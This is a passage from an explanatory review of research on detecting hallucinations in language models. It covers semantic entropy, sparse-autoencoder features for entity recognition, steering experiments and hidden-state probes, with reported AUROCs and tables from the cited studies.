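Some of these errors are probably misconceptions the model learned. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that people often get wrong, and found an AUROC of just 0.58. Wrong answers had an average entropy of 0.115, against 0.060 for correct ones. That is a poor result for detecting lies or checking facts, but a measure of recall should give similar scores to remembered truths and falsehoods.

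Misconceptions may not explain most self-consistent errors, though. When Qwen2.5-14B made one, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. A popular misconception would probably have affected both models, although the larger one may have learned more of the correct answers. Other possible causes include shortcuts, and models can also be consistently wrong about facts they have stored.

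The hidden states contain some information that the repeated answers don't. Tan and colleagues trained a probe to detect self-consistent errors, and it had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 on familiar data. This was well above semantic entropy, but below the probe's results on errors that varied between answers.

### Grouping mistakes

Semantic entropy also depends on whether the program groups answers correctly. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that separating answers that mean the same thing creates false disagreement, while merging answers that differ in meaning hides real disagreement.

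Farquhar and colleagues give an example of splitting. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". Because the full date entails the year but not the reverse, the program put the two answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation. If three answers in ten gave only the year and the rest gave the full date, the entropy would be 0.61, instead of 0 if all ten were grouped together.

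Added detail can cause a larger error. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes a case where almost all the samples gave Canberra as Australia's capital, but several added invented history or statistics. The short answers didn't entail the longer ones, so the entropy was near its maximum. Extracting a short answer from each sample before grouping fixed this. The original score was wrong for the claim about Canberra, but it was partly right as a measure of how much was recalled and how much was fabricated, because some samples did contain fabrications.

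Two audits suggest how common grouping mistakes are. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that grouping by entailment was 94% accurate on short answers, and that most errors came from putting different ways of saying "I don't know" in separate groups. *Anchor and Check* (2026), which used a smaller entailment model, checked 200 pairs of merged answers and found that 8% clearly didn't belong together. In the same study, replacing exact word matching with entailment lowered AUROC by 1 to 3 points on two sets of short trivia answers. Entailment is most useful when answers are sentences, because sentences can be phrased in more ways.

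### Questions with several right answers

Repeated answers can differ because a question has many correct answers, even when the model recalls each one. If a model is asked ten times to name a novel by Charles Dickens and recalls a different title each time, its answers have an entropy of 2.30 nats, the same as ten different invented birthdays.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or data, and epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues don't separate the two. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) gives "Who won the championship in 2024?" as an example of aleatoric uncertainty, because the question doesn't name a sport. A precise question about an obscure fact would be an example of epistemic uncertainty, but both kinds can produce the same spread of answers.

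*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that correct responses got higher uncertainty scores when a question had several acceptable answers, so their scores overlapped more with those of wrong responses. When a question was ambiguous, models often answered consistently under one interpretation and got low scores, so low entropy doesn't show that a question was clear.

*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that consistency measures are guaranteed to track missing knowledge only when the question itself adds no uncertainty. In the same work, the performance of these measures fell almost to chance on ambiguous questions. Ordinary requests are often ambiguous, while the questions about birthdays and birthplaces common in recall research mostly are not.

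### Cheaper and finer estimates

Ten samples contain at most ten different meanings, so the discrete semantic entropy calculated from them cannot exceed ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. If a model gave 365 possible birthdays equal probability, the true entropy would be ln 365, or about 5.90 nats. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) confirms that discrete semantic entropy underestimates the true value, and corrects for meanings that the samples missed.

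Part of the correction counts the answers that appear only once. In the Australian example, Melbourne is the only such answer among ten, which suggests that roughly 10% of the probability belongs to cities not yet sampled. If all ten answers differed, the samples would have captured very little of the range of possible answers. The corrected estimate detected wrong answers better than other versions of semantic entropy. Estimating the number of meanings, without calculating entropy, also performed very well.

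Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, reduced the number of samples instead. Their method starts with a range of possible distributions over meanings and updates it after each answer. If a model answers "Canberra" twice, the discrete version gives an entropy of 0, but this method gives a value above 0 because further samples could still produce other answers. It also uses the probability of each answer, which lets it work with a single sample. If the model gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.95, all other answers together can have at most 0.05, so the entropy estimate drops. The method can also take more samples for questions where the estimate is still uncertain.

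On average, Ciosek and colleagues needed 59% as many samples to match the AUROC of the original method. The gain was largest with very few samples. For Llama 2 on TriviaQA, their method had an AUROC of 0.737 with two samples, against 0.670 for discrete semantic entropy. With five samples, the scores were 0.763 and 0.734.

Other methods replace strict groups with degrees of similarity. Li and Du (2026) point out in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* that strict grouping can depend on the order of the answers and on a single mistaken entailment judgment. They give each pair of answers a similarity score and let an answer belong partly to several groups, so "1998" and "1 October 1998" would overlap rather than count as the same or different. Their score combines entailment with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place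 texts on similar topics close together. Embeddings alone worked worst, since two answers can be about the same topic and still contradict each other. In tests on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, partial membership beat strict grouping on all four datasets.

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes two other ways to generate the samples. One steers the model towards answers with different meanings, and the other has a model write clarified versions of the question before answering them.

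Sampling more answers helps only up to a point. Li and Du found that their results improved quickly up to about ten samples and hardly at all after that. *Anchor and Check* found that ten samples did no better than five on three models.

### Results on newer models

The average of 0.790 from 2024 doesn't hold for every current model and task. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested 13 methods on seven datasets in *From Tokens to Semantics*, using models that included GPT-5.4. They sampled ten answers per question, or 20 for images of handwritten cheques. For GPT-5.4, the table compares standard semantic entropy, a version based on degrees of similarity, and a score based on token probabilities.

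| Dataset | Standard semantic entropy | Degrees of similarity | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Financial summaries | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Multi-step questions | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Questions on regulatory filings | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

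Standard semantic entropy performed at or near chance on four of the seven datasets. Depending on the dataset, 39% to 99% of the questions that produced hallucinations had all their answers in one group, which makes the entropy zero.

This doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-5.4 repeated the same errors every time. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings, not by entailment, and two summaries that differ in one figure can have nearly identical embeddings. On the summaries and the cheques, the version based on degrees of similarity scored 0.75 or more from the same answers, so the answers did vary in a useful way that the strict groups had hidden. On finance and law questions, that version remained close to chance, which fits better with GPT-5.4 repeating its errors.

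The results are also less precise than their decimal places imply. No dataset had more than 200 questions, and the one on regulatory filings had 30. On every dataset, the leading method's margin of error overlapped with that of at least one other method. Several tasks gave the model a text or an image, so errors on those tasks concern reading rather than recall.

Nearly all of these studies test whether semantic entropy can find wrong answers. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) comes closer to testing for fabrication by comparing prompts about well-known entities with prompts about invented ones, for which a model can't have stored any facts. In several sizes of Bielik, a Polish language model, semantic entropy from five samples separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.83. A measure of how the model's internal activity was spread out during a single run reached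 0.94 to 0.98. But semantic entropy did better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

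## Do models recognise the entities they know about?

An invented name changed Bielik's internal activity before the model began to answer. Other models may have a more specific signal, active only for names they have facts about, or only for names they don't. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such signals in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They read the hidden state at the last token of a name, where the early layers gather information about the subject during recall.

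Researchers found one feature in Gemma 2 2B that responds to "Michael Jordan" and another that responds to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The same two features distinguish the film "12 Angry Men" from the non-existent "20 Angry Men", and the song "Yellow Submarine" from "Turquoise Submarine". If such features are reliable, they could help show whether a model has anything to recall about a subject, but not necessarily whether it has the particular fact that a question asks for.

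### Sparse autoencoders

Each number in a hidden state usually plays a part in representing many concepts, so reading the numbers one by one reveals little. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites the whole hidden state, x, as a sum of features:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

Each d is the direction of one feature, each a is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. If a feature's activity falls below a learned threshold, the autoencoder sets it to zero. Training minimises the sum of two terms:

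loss = (reconstruction error)² + λ × (number of active features)

A larger λ leaves fewer features active. For example, in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) used an autoencoder for Qwen3-1.7B that describes each hidden state, a list of 2,048 numbers, with 50 features chosen from 32,768. Those features accounted for only about half of the variation in the hidden states, so a search through features can miss information that the model has.

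The training doesn't specify any concepts, so researchers work out what a feature means afterwards by looking at the text that activates it. Ferrando and colleagues used ready-made autoencoders for the base models, the versions not yet trained as chat assistants.

### Finding features for known and unknown entities

The researchers first had to decide which entities each model knew. They took about 34,700 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, and gave the models prompts such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the cases in between. They acknowledge that a model can guess an attribute correctly, or know an entity but fail on the attributes in the test.

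They then gave every feature a separation score. For features that detect unknown entities, it is:

s = share of unknown entities that activate the feature − share of known entities that do

A feature that is active on 60% of unknown entities and 10% of known ones scores 0.5. For features that detect known entities, the score is the fraction of known entities on which the feature is active minus the fraction of unknown ones.

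A feature might score well on films but respond to something peculiar to film titles. To find more general features, the researchers took each feature's lowest score across the four types of entity, and chose the feature whose lowest score was highest. With invented scores, the choice might look like this:

| Feature | Players | Films | Songs | Cities | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
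| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Feature A has the higher average, but the method picks feature B. It also excludes features that are active on more than 2% of random tokens, since these are unlikely to be specific to names. In all three models, the best and most general features were in the middle layers.

In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) later tested how well the two chosen features work as detectors, using 800 held-out entities in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. The known-entity feature had an AUROC of 0.874 and the unknown-entity feature 0.745.

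Ferrando and colleagues also tried the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. Ideally, every title would activate the unknown-entity feature and none would activate the known-entity feature.

| Share of titles that activate the | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-entity feature | 6% | 22% | 13% |
| Unknown-entity feature | 53% | 55% | 76% |

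Some new songs may share a title with older ones, which would explain part of the first row. But in Gemma 2 2B, at least 41% of the titles activated neither feature, so the lack of an "unknown" signal is not evidence that the model knows the entity.

Familiar names are also easier to predict token by token, so the features might measure predictability instead of knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on ordinary web text and found correlations of at most 0.067 between a feature's activity and the token's predictability. However, the features are inactive on nearly all tokens, which keeps the correlation small. The known-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B is active on roughly 0.6% of tokens. If it were simply on or off, a difference of one standard deviation in predictability between the "on" and "off" tokens would give a correlation of only about 0.08. Predictability may therefore explain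 more of that feature's activity than the low correlations suggest.

### Steering the features

To see whether the features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat models by adding a feature's direction to the hidden state:

new x = x + αd

They did this at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's question. They set α between 400 and 550, which made the added vector about twice as long as the hidden state. They then counted how often the model declined to answer for lack of information rather than for safety.

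Gemma 2 2B already refused some of the 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity feature raised refusals to nearly 100% for all four entity types, and also made the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-entity feature reduced refusals slightly. The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player, but invented an answer with this feature added.

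The researchers also altered the model's weights so that no layer could write in the direction of the unknown-entity feature, and refusals fell sharply. This is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on pushing the feature to an extreme value. The autoencoders were trained on the base models, so chat training seems to have used a distinction the models had already learned.

The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the known-entity feature didn't reduce refusals. Increasing the steering strength, α, doesn't always produce a stronger effect. Gemma 2 2B normally answers "Berlin" when asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born. With α at 200 it refused to answer, at 500 it called him a professional soccer player, and at 1,000 its reply began with stray characters.

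The features also affect the attention heads that extract attributes during recall. One of these heads in Gemma 2 2B raises the scores of "NBA", "basketball" and "Clippers" when the subject is the player Kawhi Leonard. Such heads pay more attention to names the model knows. Adding the unknown-entity feature reduced that attention even for known names, and adding the known-entity feature increased it for unknown ones. Ferrando and colleagues compared these changes with the effects of ten random features:

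| Model | Known-entity feature raised attention more | Unknown-entity feature lowered attention more |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The exception is the unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 9B, although the next-best feature of that kind passed 9 of the 10 comparisons. These results suggest how a recognition failure could cause a recall failure. If the model fails to recognise a name, its later layers may take too little information from it to extract a fact that the weights contain.

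### A feature for uncertainty

Ferrando and colleagues searched separately for features that predict wrong answers. They used Gemma 2B, an older chat model, and left out the questions it refused to answer. They read the hidden state at the last token before the answer, when the model has processed the whole question. They then compared each feature's average activity before correct and incorrect answers.

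The best feature separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, it is active on statements about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation". It could represent uncertainty in general, including uncertainty described in the text. The labels here mark whether a particular answer is wrong, whereas those used to find recognition features mark whether the model knows anything about the subject. The test covered only films, cities and songs because the model refused almost every question about players.

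### Refusal by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how similar features interact in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained 30 million features to imitate the model's feed-forward networks. For a given prompt, they graphed which features activate or suppress others. The graph describes the imitation, so they checked it by changing the same features in the original model.

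Claude completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball" when the text was given without the usual chat format. The model had no information about anyone of that name, and a sport is the most likely kind of word to come next. In the chat format, asking which sport he plays produced an apology and a statement that Claude could find no record of him.

According to the graph, when Claude answers as an assistant, features related to sport push it towards naming a sport, while "can't answer" features push it towards an apology. The "can't answer" features are on by default because they receive input from features that are active in any conversation between a user and an assistant. They are activated further by features for unfamiliar names, which also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.

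For Claude to answer, something has to suppress the "can't answer" features. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features related to him activated others that represent known entities and known answers. These suppressed the "can't answer" features, and Claude replied "Basketball".

Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by intervening on both prompts. When they activated the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, Claude named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they suppressed those features in the Jordan prompt, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

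Activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make Claude refuse the question about Jordan, although the graph shows these features promoting refusal. The known-answer features may have outweighed them, or the graph may lack part of the mechanism. The interventions that did work had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activity, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that their account is incomplete.

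Their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes. It also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can't test whether recognition features change how much attention a name receives, as they did in Gemma and Llama.

### Recognising a name without knowing the answer

The same mechanism can produce an error when a name is familiar but the fact is missing. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Claude gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the project, Claude replied that it could not confidently name a paper.

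Several of the known-entity and known-answer features from the Jordan prompt were active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and none were active for Batson. When the researchers strongly suppressed these features in the Karpathy prompt, the "can't answer" features became more active and Claude eventually refused. When they activated the same features in the Batson prompt, Claude invented a paper. Claude probably recognised Karpathy's name, which turned off the default refusal, and then guessed from what it knew about his field.

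The Karpathy answer is similar to an associated hallucination, such as giving Chicago as Obama's birthplace. Claude had learned that Karpathy works on deep learning and that the ImageNet paper is a landmark in the field, but neither fact supports the answer. A detector that relies on recognition would probably count the answer as recalled.

The rule for labelling entities in Gemma and Llama allows the same confusion. A film counts as known if the model gets its genre and release date right, even if it invents the director, the screenwriter and the cast. The features at a title also can't depend on what the prompt asks afterwards. They would be the same whether the prompt asked for the director of "12 Angry Men" or its running time, so they can't show which of these facts the model has stored.

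A larger test found a wide gap between recognition and knowledge. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, collected the names of 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, and 240 invented names. A probe on the hidden states of Qwen3-14B distinguished the real names from the invented ones with an AUROC of 0.859. But when the model was asked who or what 240 of the real names referred to, it gave mostly correct answers for only 7.

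Some of that AUROC comes from the names themselves. A classifier that saw only the letters in each name reached 0.786, so invented names evidently look different from real ones. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found a similar clue in Gemma 2 2B, using questions about invented places such as "Norlandia". They could identify invented names with 83% accuracy from just the length of the vector that represents a name before the first layer.

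Even so, there is evidence that familiarity depends on what a model has learned. Brzezinka divided the real entities into ten bands by how often people viewed their Polish Wikipedia pages. In Bielik-11B, familiarity scores rose with popularity (a rank correlation of 0.57), and the share of correct answers rose from 6% in the least popular band to 68% in the most popular. In Qwen3-14B, the correlation was only 0.11. Further training on Polish text raised the correlation in two other models, from 0.10 to 0.28 and from 0.19 to 0.36. The names' spelling can't explain these increases, because the names were the same before and after.

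### Do models use these features?

Steering a feature to an extreme value shows that it can affect the output, but the model may never produce such a value on its own. Che and Li therefore repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B with more realistic values. They counted any reply that gave no real answer as a refusal.

The original method still worked. With α at 400, refusals on 400 questions about unknown entities rose from 33% to 79%. Che and Li then changed the unknown-entity feature only at the last token of the name. Refusals rose by 1.5 percentage points, within the margin of error, when they set the feature to a high value from its normal range, and by 12 points when they set it to the much higher value reached in the original steering.

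They ran a similar test on the known-entity feature, using things that have two names. For example, they asked Gemma about the game Battlefield Play4Free by that name and by the abbreviation "BFP4F". Across 500 such pairs, accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name than with the rare one. Copying the whole hidden state from the common name to the rare one recovered nearly all of this gain (10.6 points), while copying only the value of the known-entity feature lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. So the information that helped Gemma answer was in the hidden state at the name, but not in this feature.

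Che and Li also matched questions about known entities with questions about unknown ones and swapped the features' values between them. They did the same with a broader signal, the direction from the average hidden state for known entities to the average for unknown ones. The percentages are the share of the normal difference in refusals that each swap produced or removed.

| Signal | Value from the unknown entity copied to the known one | Value from the known entity copied to the unknown one |
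|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 20% |
| Average direction, Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
| Average direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |

Neither of the two single features had any effect clearly different from zero. The average directions had larger effects, so familiarity seems to influence refusals, but through more than one feature. In Llama, adding the average direction was almost enough to produce a refusal, but removing it made little difference, perhaps because other parts of the model carried the same information.

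These results are compatible with the earlier finding that refusals fell when Ferrando and colleagues removed the unknown-entity direction from all of the weights, because Che and Li changed the features at only one token and one layer. In a separate test, removing a different direction, which controls refusals to follow instructions, lowered refusals by 5 points when done at a single place and by 45 when done everywhere. The unknown-entity direction could likewise affect refusals across the whole model while having little effect at the name alone.

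A feature can also be a good detector without affecting the model's behaviour. Galeone and colleagues found another feature in Gemma 2 2B that was active on 88% of their invented names and none of the real ones. Amplifying it by up to 50 times did not change how often the model refused. Such a feature may still be useful for measuring familiarity, since it only needs to track what the model has learned. But if the model doesn't use the feature, there is less reason to expect the feature to keep working as a detector on other kinds of question.

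### Tests on newer models

Brzezinka steered Gemma-4-12B along a familiarity direction, calculated from the difference between well-known athletes and obscure or invented ones. Each row of the table covers 42 athletes and gives the share of questions that the model refused. For the last two groups, Brzezinka's main results do not include steering towards "unfamiliar".

| Athletes | No steering | Towards "familiar" | Towards "unfamiliar" |
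|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 24% | 0% | 100% |
| Obscure | 81% | 0% | – |
| Invented | 64% | 0% | – |

When pushed towards "familiar", the model wrote a fluent reply about every obscure or invented athlete. Pushes of the same strength in random directions never caused a refusal but made the output incoherent.

By Brzezinka's formula, these pushes were about 13% and 39% of the length of the hidden state, much smaller than the pushes of about 200% in the Gemma 2 experiments. However, Brzezinka applied them at every token while the model wrote its answer, and calculated the direction from the same athletes used in the test. As Brzezinka points out, the experiment shows that the direction can control refusals, but not that the model normally uses it to decide whether to refuse.

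Gemma-4 was also the only model family in the comparison that ever refused. The largest Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models each gave 1,600 answers without refusing, though probes could distinguish real from invented names in all of them. Familiarity alone did not determine when Gemma-4 refused. It refused 52 to 64% of the time when asked about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% when asked about cities.

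Refusal isn't the default in every model, either. Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 questions, and it answered 402 wrongly and refused 147. All the refusals were on questions about the period after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions mentioned a year. When asked about obscure facts from before that date, the model gave wrong answers about two thirds of the time and never refused. It seems to attempt an answer unless a recent date or some similar cue triggers a refusal.

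Llama 3.2 3B behaved more like Claude, refusing 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it failed to answer correctly. Kazei suggests that the default depends on how developers train a model after its initial training on text. This explanation fits the difference in behaviour, but Kazei did not trace the circuit in Llama.

Kazei also searched all 32,768 Qwen features for one that marks wrong answers. Several features were active during refusals, including one that makes the model more likely to open with "As of", but the features most associated with wrong answers concerned topics and phrasing. If a model fabricates by answering in the ordinary way with a fact missing, there may be no "fabrication" feature. The search can't rule one out, though, because it covered only one layer and used an autoencoder that captured only half of the variation.

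Models also refuse for reasons other than missing knowledge. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on closely matched requests, such as one for a fictional person's phone number and one for a real person's. A model should refuse the first because there is nothing to know, and the second to protect privacy. In the early and middle layers, both kinds of refusal shifted the hidden state in much the same direction, and they diverged clearly only in the last few layers. A feature that predicts refusal may therefore be active when a model knows the subject well but treats the request as sensitive.

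## Can a classifier on hidden states detect fabricated answers?

With a sparse autoencoder, researchers search thousands of features for one that separates known names from unknown ones. To train a probe, they first choose what to detect and label examples of it, then fit a small classifier to the model's hidden states. Because the probe can use every number in a hidden state, it can detect signals that no single feature captures. But it learns whatever best predicts its labels, and in most studies the labels mark whether an answer is wrong, not whether the model had any relevant information stored.

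### Building a probe

Most probes follow the same recipe:

1. Collect answers from a model, or sentences for it to read.
2. Label each one, for example 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right.
3. Choose a token and a layer, and save the hidden state, h, at that point for every example.
4. Find a weight for each number in the hidden state, and a constant b, that together turn h into a probability.
5. Test the result on examples left out of step 4.

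The formula in step 4 is:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here w·h means multiplying each number in the hidden state by its weight and adding up the results. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. If a hidden state had three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), with weights (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 0.3, the total would be 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.3 = 0.8, and p would be about 0.69.

Fitting the classifier means searching for the weights with the lowest loss. For one example, the loss is −ln p if the label is 1 and −ln(1 − p) if it is 0, where p is the predicted probability that the label is 1. For a wrong answer, which has label 1, the loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 4.6 when p is 0.01.

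A hidden state in a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters has about 4,000 numbers, so a probe has about 4,000 weights. It may be trained on far fewer examples. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) fitted each probe to about 280. A probe with so many weights can match its training examples by coincidence, so it has to be tested on new examples. Many researchers also use regularisation, a penalty on large weights that makes the probe less likely to fit such coincidences.

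The best layer to probe differs between models. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces knowledge from training data to a model's answers, tried every layer and kept the one with the highest AUROC on a separate development set. Choosing the layer on the test set would inflate the probe's score, because the highest of 30 or more scores is partly luck.

### True and false sentences

The probe in *LUMOS* follows a design from Azaria and Mitchell's *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). They ran 6,084 sentences on six topics through two open models, OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B. For five of the topics, they took true sentences from tables of facts, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and made false ones by substituting a value from another row, such as 34. Their classifier was a small neural network instead of a single weighted sum, and its input was the hidden state at the end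 of the sentence. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed just by learning what true sentences about one topic look like.

The probe's average accuracy at the best layer was 71% for OPT and 83% for Llama 2, where guessing would give about 50%. The same classifier was only 54% accurate when it used BERT, an older language model, to represent the sentences. OPT itself was also 54% accurate when it was shown a few labelled sentences and asked to judge the next one.

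For Llama 2, the probe's accuracy ranged from 92% on cities to 69% on chemical elements. Azaria and Mitchell suspect that the models' training text has more about cities than about elements. If so, the probe depends partly on the model's stored knowledge, since a model with no information about indium has no basis for telling true sentences about it from false ones. But the labels mark only whether each sentence is true, and the models didn't write the sentences, so they weren't recalling or fabricating anything.

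The probe did worse on 245 sentences that OPT had written itself and three people had fact-checked. Its accuracy was 56 to 64%, depending on the layer, and its AUROC was 0.66 to 0.76. It overestimated the share of true sentences, classifying about 70% as true when only 49% were. Using some of the sentences to set a stricter cut-off for "true" raised accuracy on the rest to between 65 and 71%.

### Estimating knowledge before an answer

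In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) labelled subjects instead of sentences. They asked each model an average of about five questions on each of 3,472 subjects, and used the share it answered correctly as the subject's label. For example, Pythia 12B correctly answered 67% of 12 questions about George Washington.

The model's input contained none of these questions, only the text "This document describes George Washington". The probe used the hidden state at the last token of the name, averaged over three layers about three quarters of the way through the model. It estimated the share, which gave a graded score, whereas Ferrando and colleagues had sorted entities into known and unknown.

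Across six models, the correlation between the estimated and actual shares was 0.58 to 0.68. Squaring these figures shows that the probe accounted for between a third and just under half of the variation between subjects. The number of views of a subject's Wikipedia page was a much weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.25 to 0.32.

Gottesman and Geva also trained probes to predict the share of true claims in a model's biography of a person, as checked against Wikipedia. This share is like the recall ratio R, except that it counts true claims instead of recalled ones. The probes' predictions correlated with the actual shares at 0.66 for Vicuna 13B and up to 0.77 for Pythia 12B. For Vicuna, however, an adjusted measure of the person's popularity reached 0.65, so the probe was barely better than popularity alone.

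Further training gave better evidence that the probe responds to knowledge. When Gottesman and Geva trained Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about one subject at a time, the model's accuracy on that subject rose by an average of 16 percentage points, and the original probe's estimate rose by 18. The training also made the model less accurate on other subjects, but the probe's estimates for them barely changed.

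To find out why, they picked 85 of these other subjects, on which accuracy had fallen from 50% to 24%. They copied each subject's hidden states from an intermediate layer into the second-to-last layer, skipping the layers in between. On average, this brought accuracy back to within about one point of its original level. The hidden states still contained the facts, but the later layers had stopped the model from producing them. In this case, the probe tracked what the model had stored about a subject better than the model's answers did.

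Its estimate covers the subject as a whole. It might predict that a model will answer 55% of questions about Napoleon correctly, but not whether the model will correctly name the military academy he attended. The estimates also tend to be too high for subjects on which a model's accuracy is low and too low for those on which its accuracy is highest.

### The tokens that carry the answer

To judge a particular statement, a probe has to read the statement itself. Azaria and Mitchell give the example of a model that begins a sentence about a Moroccan town with "Tiztoutine has a population of" but has no figure stored. The model then has to guess the number, which is the only fabricated part of the sentence.

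Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested which tokens are most useful for detection. They let versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B answer questions freely, so an answer might begin "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". They define the exact answer tokens as those where a change would affect whether the answer is right. The tokens of "Hartford" are the exact answer tokens in this example. The researchers had a language model pick out these tokens.

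The AUROCs for detecting wrong answers from the chat versions of the two models were:

| Token the probe reads | Mistral, trivia | Mistral, maths | Llama, trivia | Llama, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

Orgad and colleagues trained probes at every token and found a strong signal just after the question. It faded as the model wrote its introductory words, peaked at the exact answer, and rose again more weakly near the end. They interpret the early signal as a sign of whether the model can answer the question. Focusing on the exact answer also helped simpler methods. For Mistral on trivia, a score based on the least confident token had an AUROC of 0.63 over the whole response and 0.75 over the exact answer.

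The labels came from comparing each response with a reference answer, so a lucky guess counted as correct and a learned misconception counted as an error. Orgad and colleagues also asked each trivia question 30 times and trained separate probes to recognise different patterns of answers. The probes did well at identifying questions with more than ten different answers (AUROC 0.84 to 0.90), but did poorly on questions that got the same wrong answer at least half the time (0.59 to 0.67). Tan and colleagues detected such self-consistent errors better, though they used a stricter definition and trained a probe specifically for them.

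The signal can also identify a correct answer that the model rarely gives. Orgad and colleagues used the probe to choose the answer most likely to be correct from the 30 given to each question. On questions where Mistral usually repeated one wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one, this raised accuracy by as much as 30 to 40 percentage points.

### Detecting fabrications in long answers

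A long answer can mix recalled and fabricated details in a single sentence, so one score for the whole answer can't separate them. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi et al., 2025) trained probes to score each token as the model writes it.

Obeso and colleagues collected about 25,000 training answers from five open models. Most were long answers to questions about science, history, law, medicine and famous people. The prompts for these long answers asked for as many names, dates and numbers as possible. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, which could search the web, then marked the entities in each long answer, including people, places, dates, quantities and citations. It looked for evidence and labelled each entity "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". An entity had to be right in context, so a real date attached to the wrong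 event should not be labelled "Supported". The researchers counted entities with either of the other two labels as hallucinations.

The basic probe uses the formula p = σ(w·h + b) at every token. It reads a layer 95% of the way through the model, which is layer 30 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. The difficulty is that a marked entity can be longer than the mistake in it. If "born in 2002" has the wrong year, perhaps only the final "02" is wrong, and teaching the probe to flag "born" and "in" would be a mistake. Obeso and colleagues therefore combine two losses:

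total loss = (1 − ω) × token loss + ω × span loss

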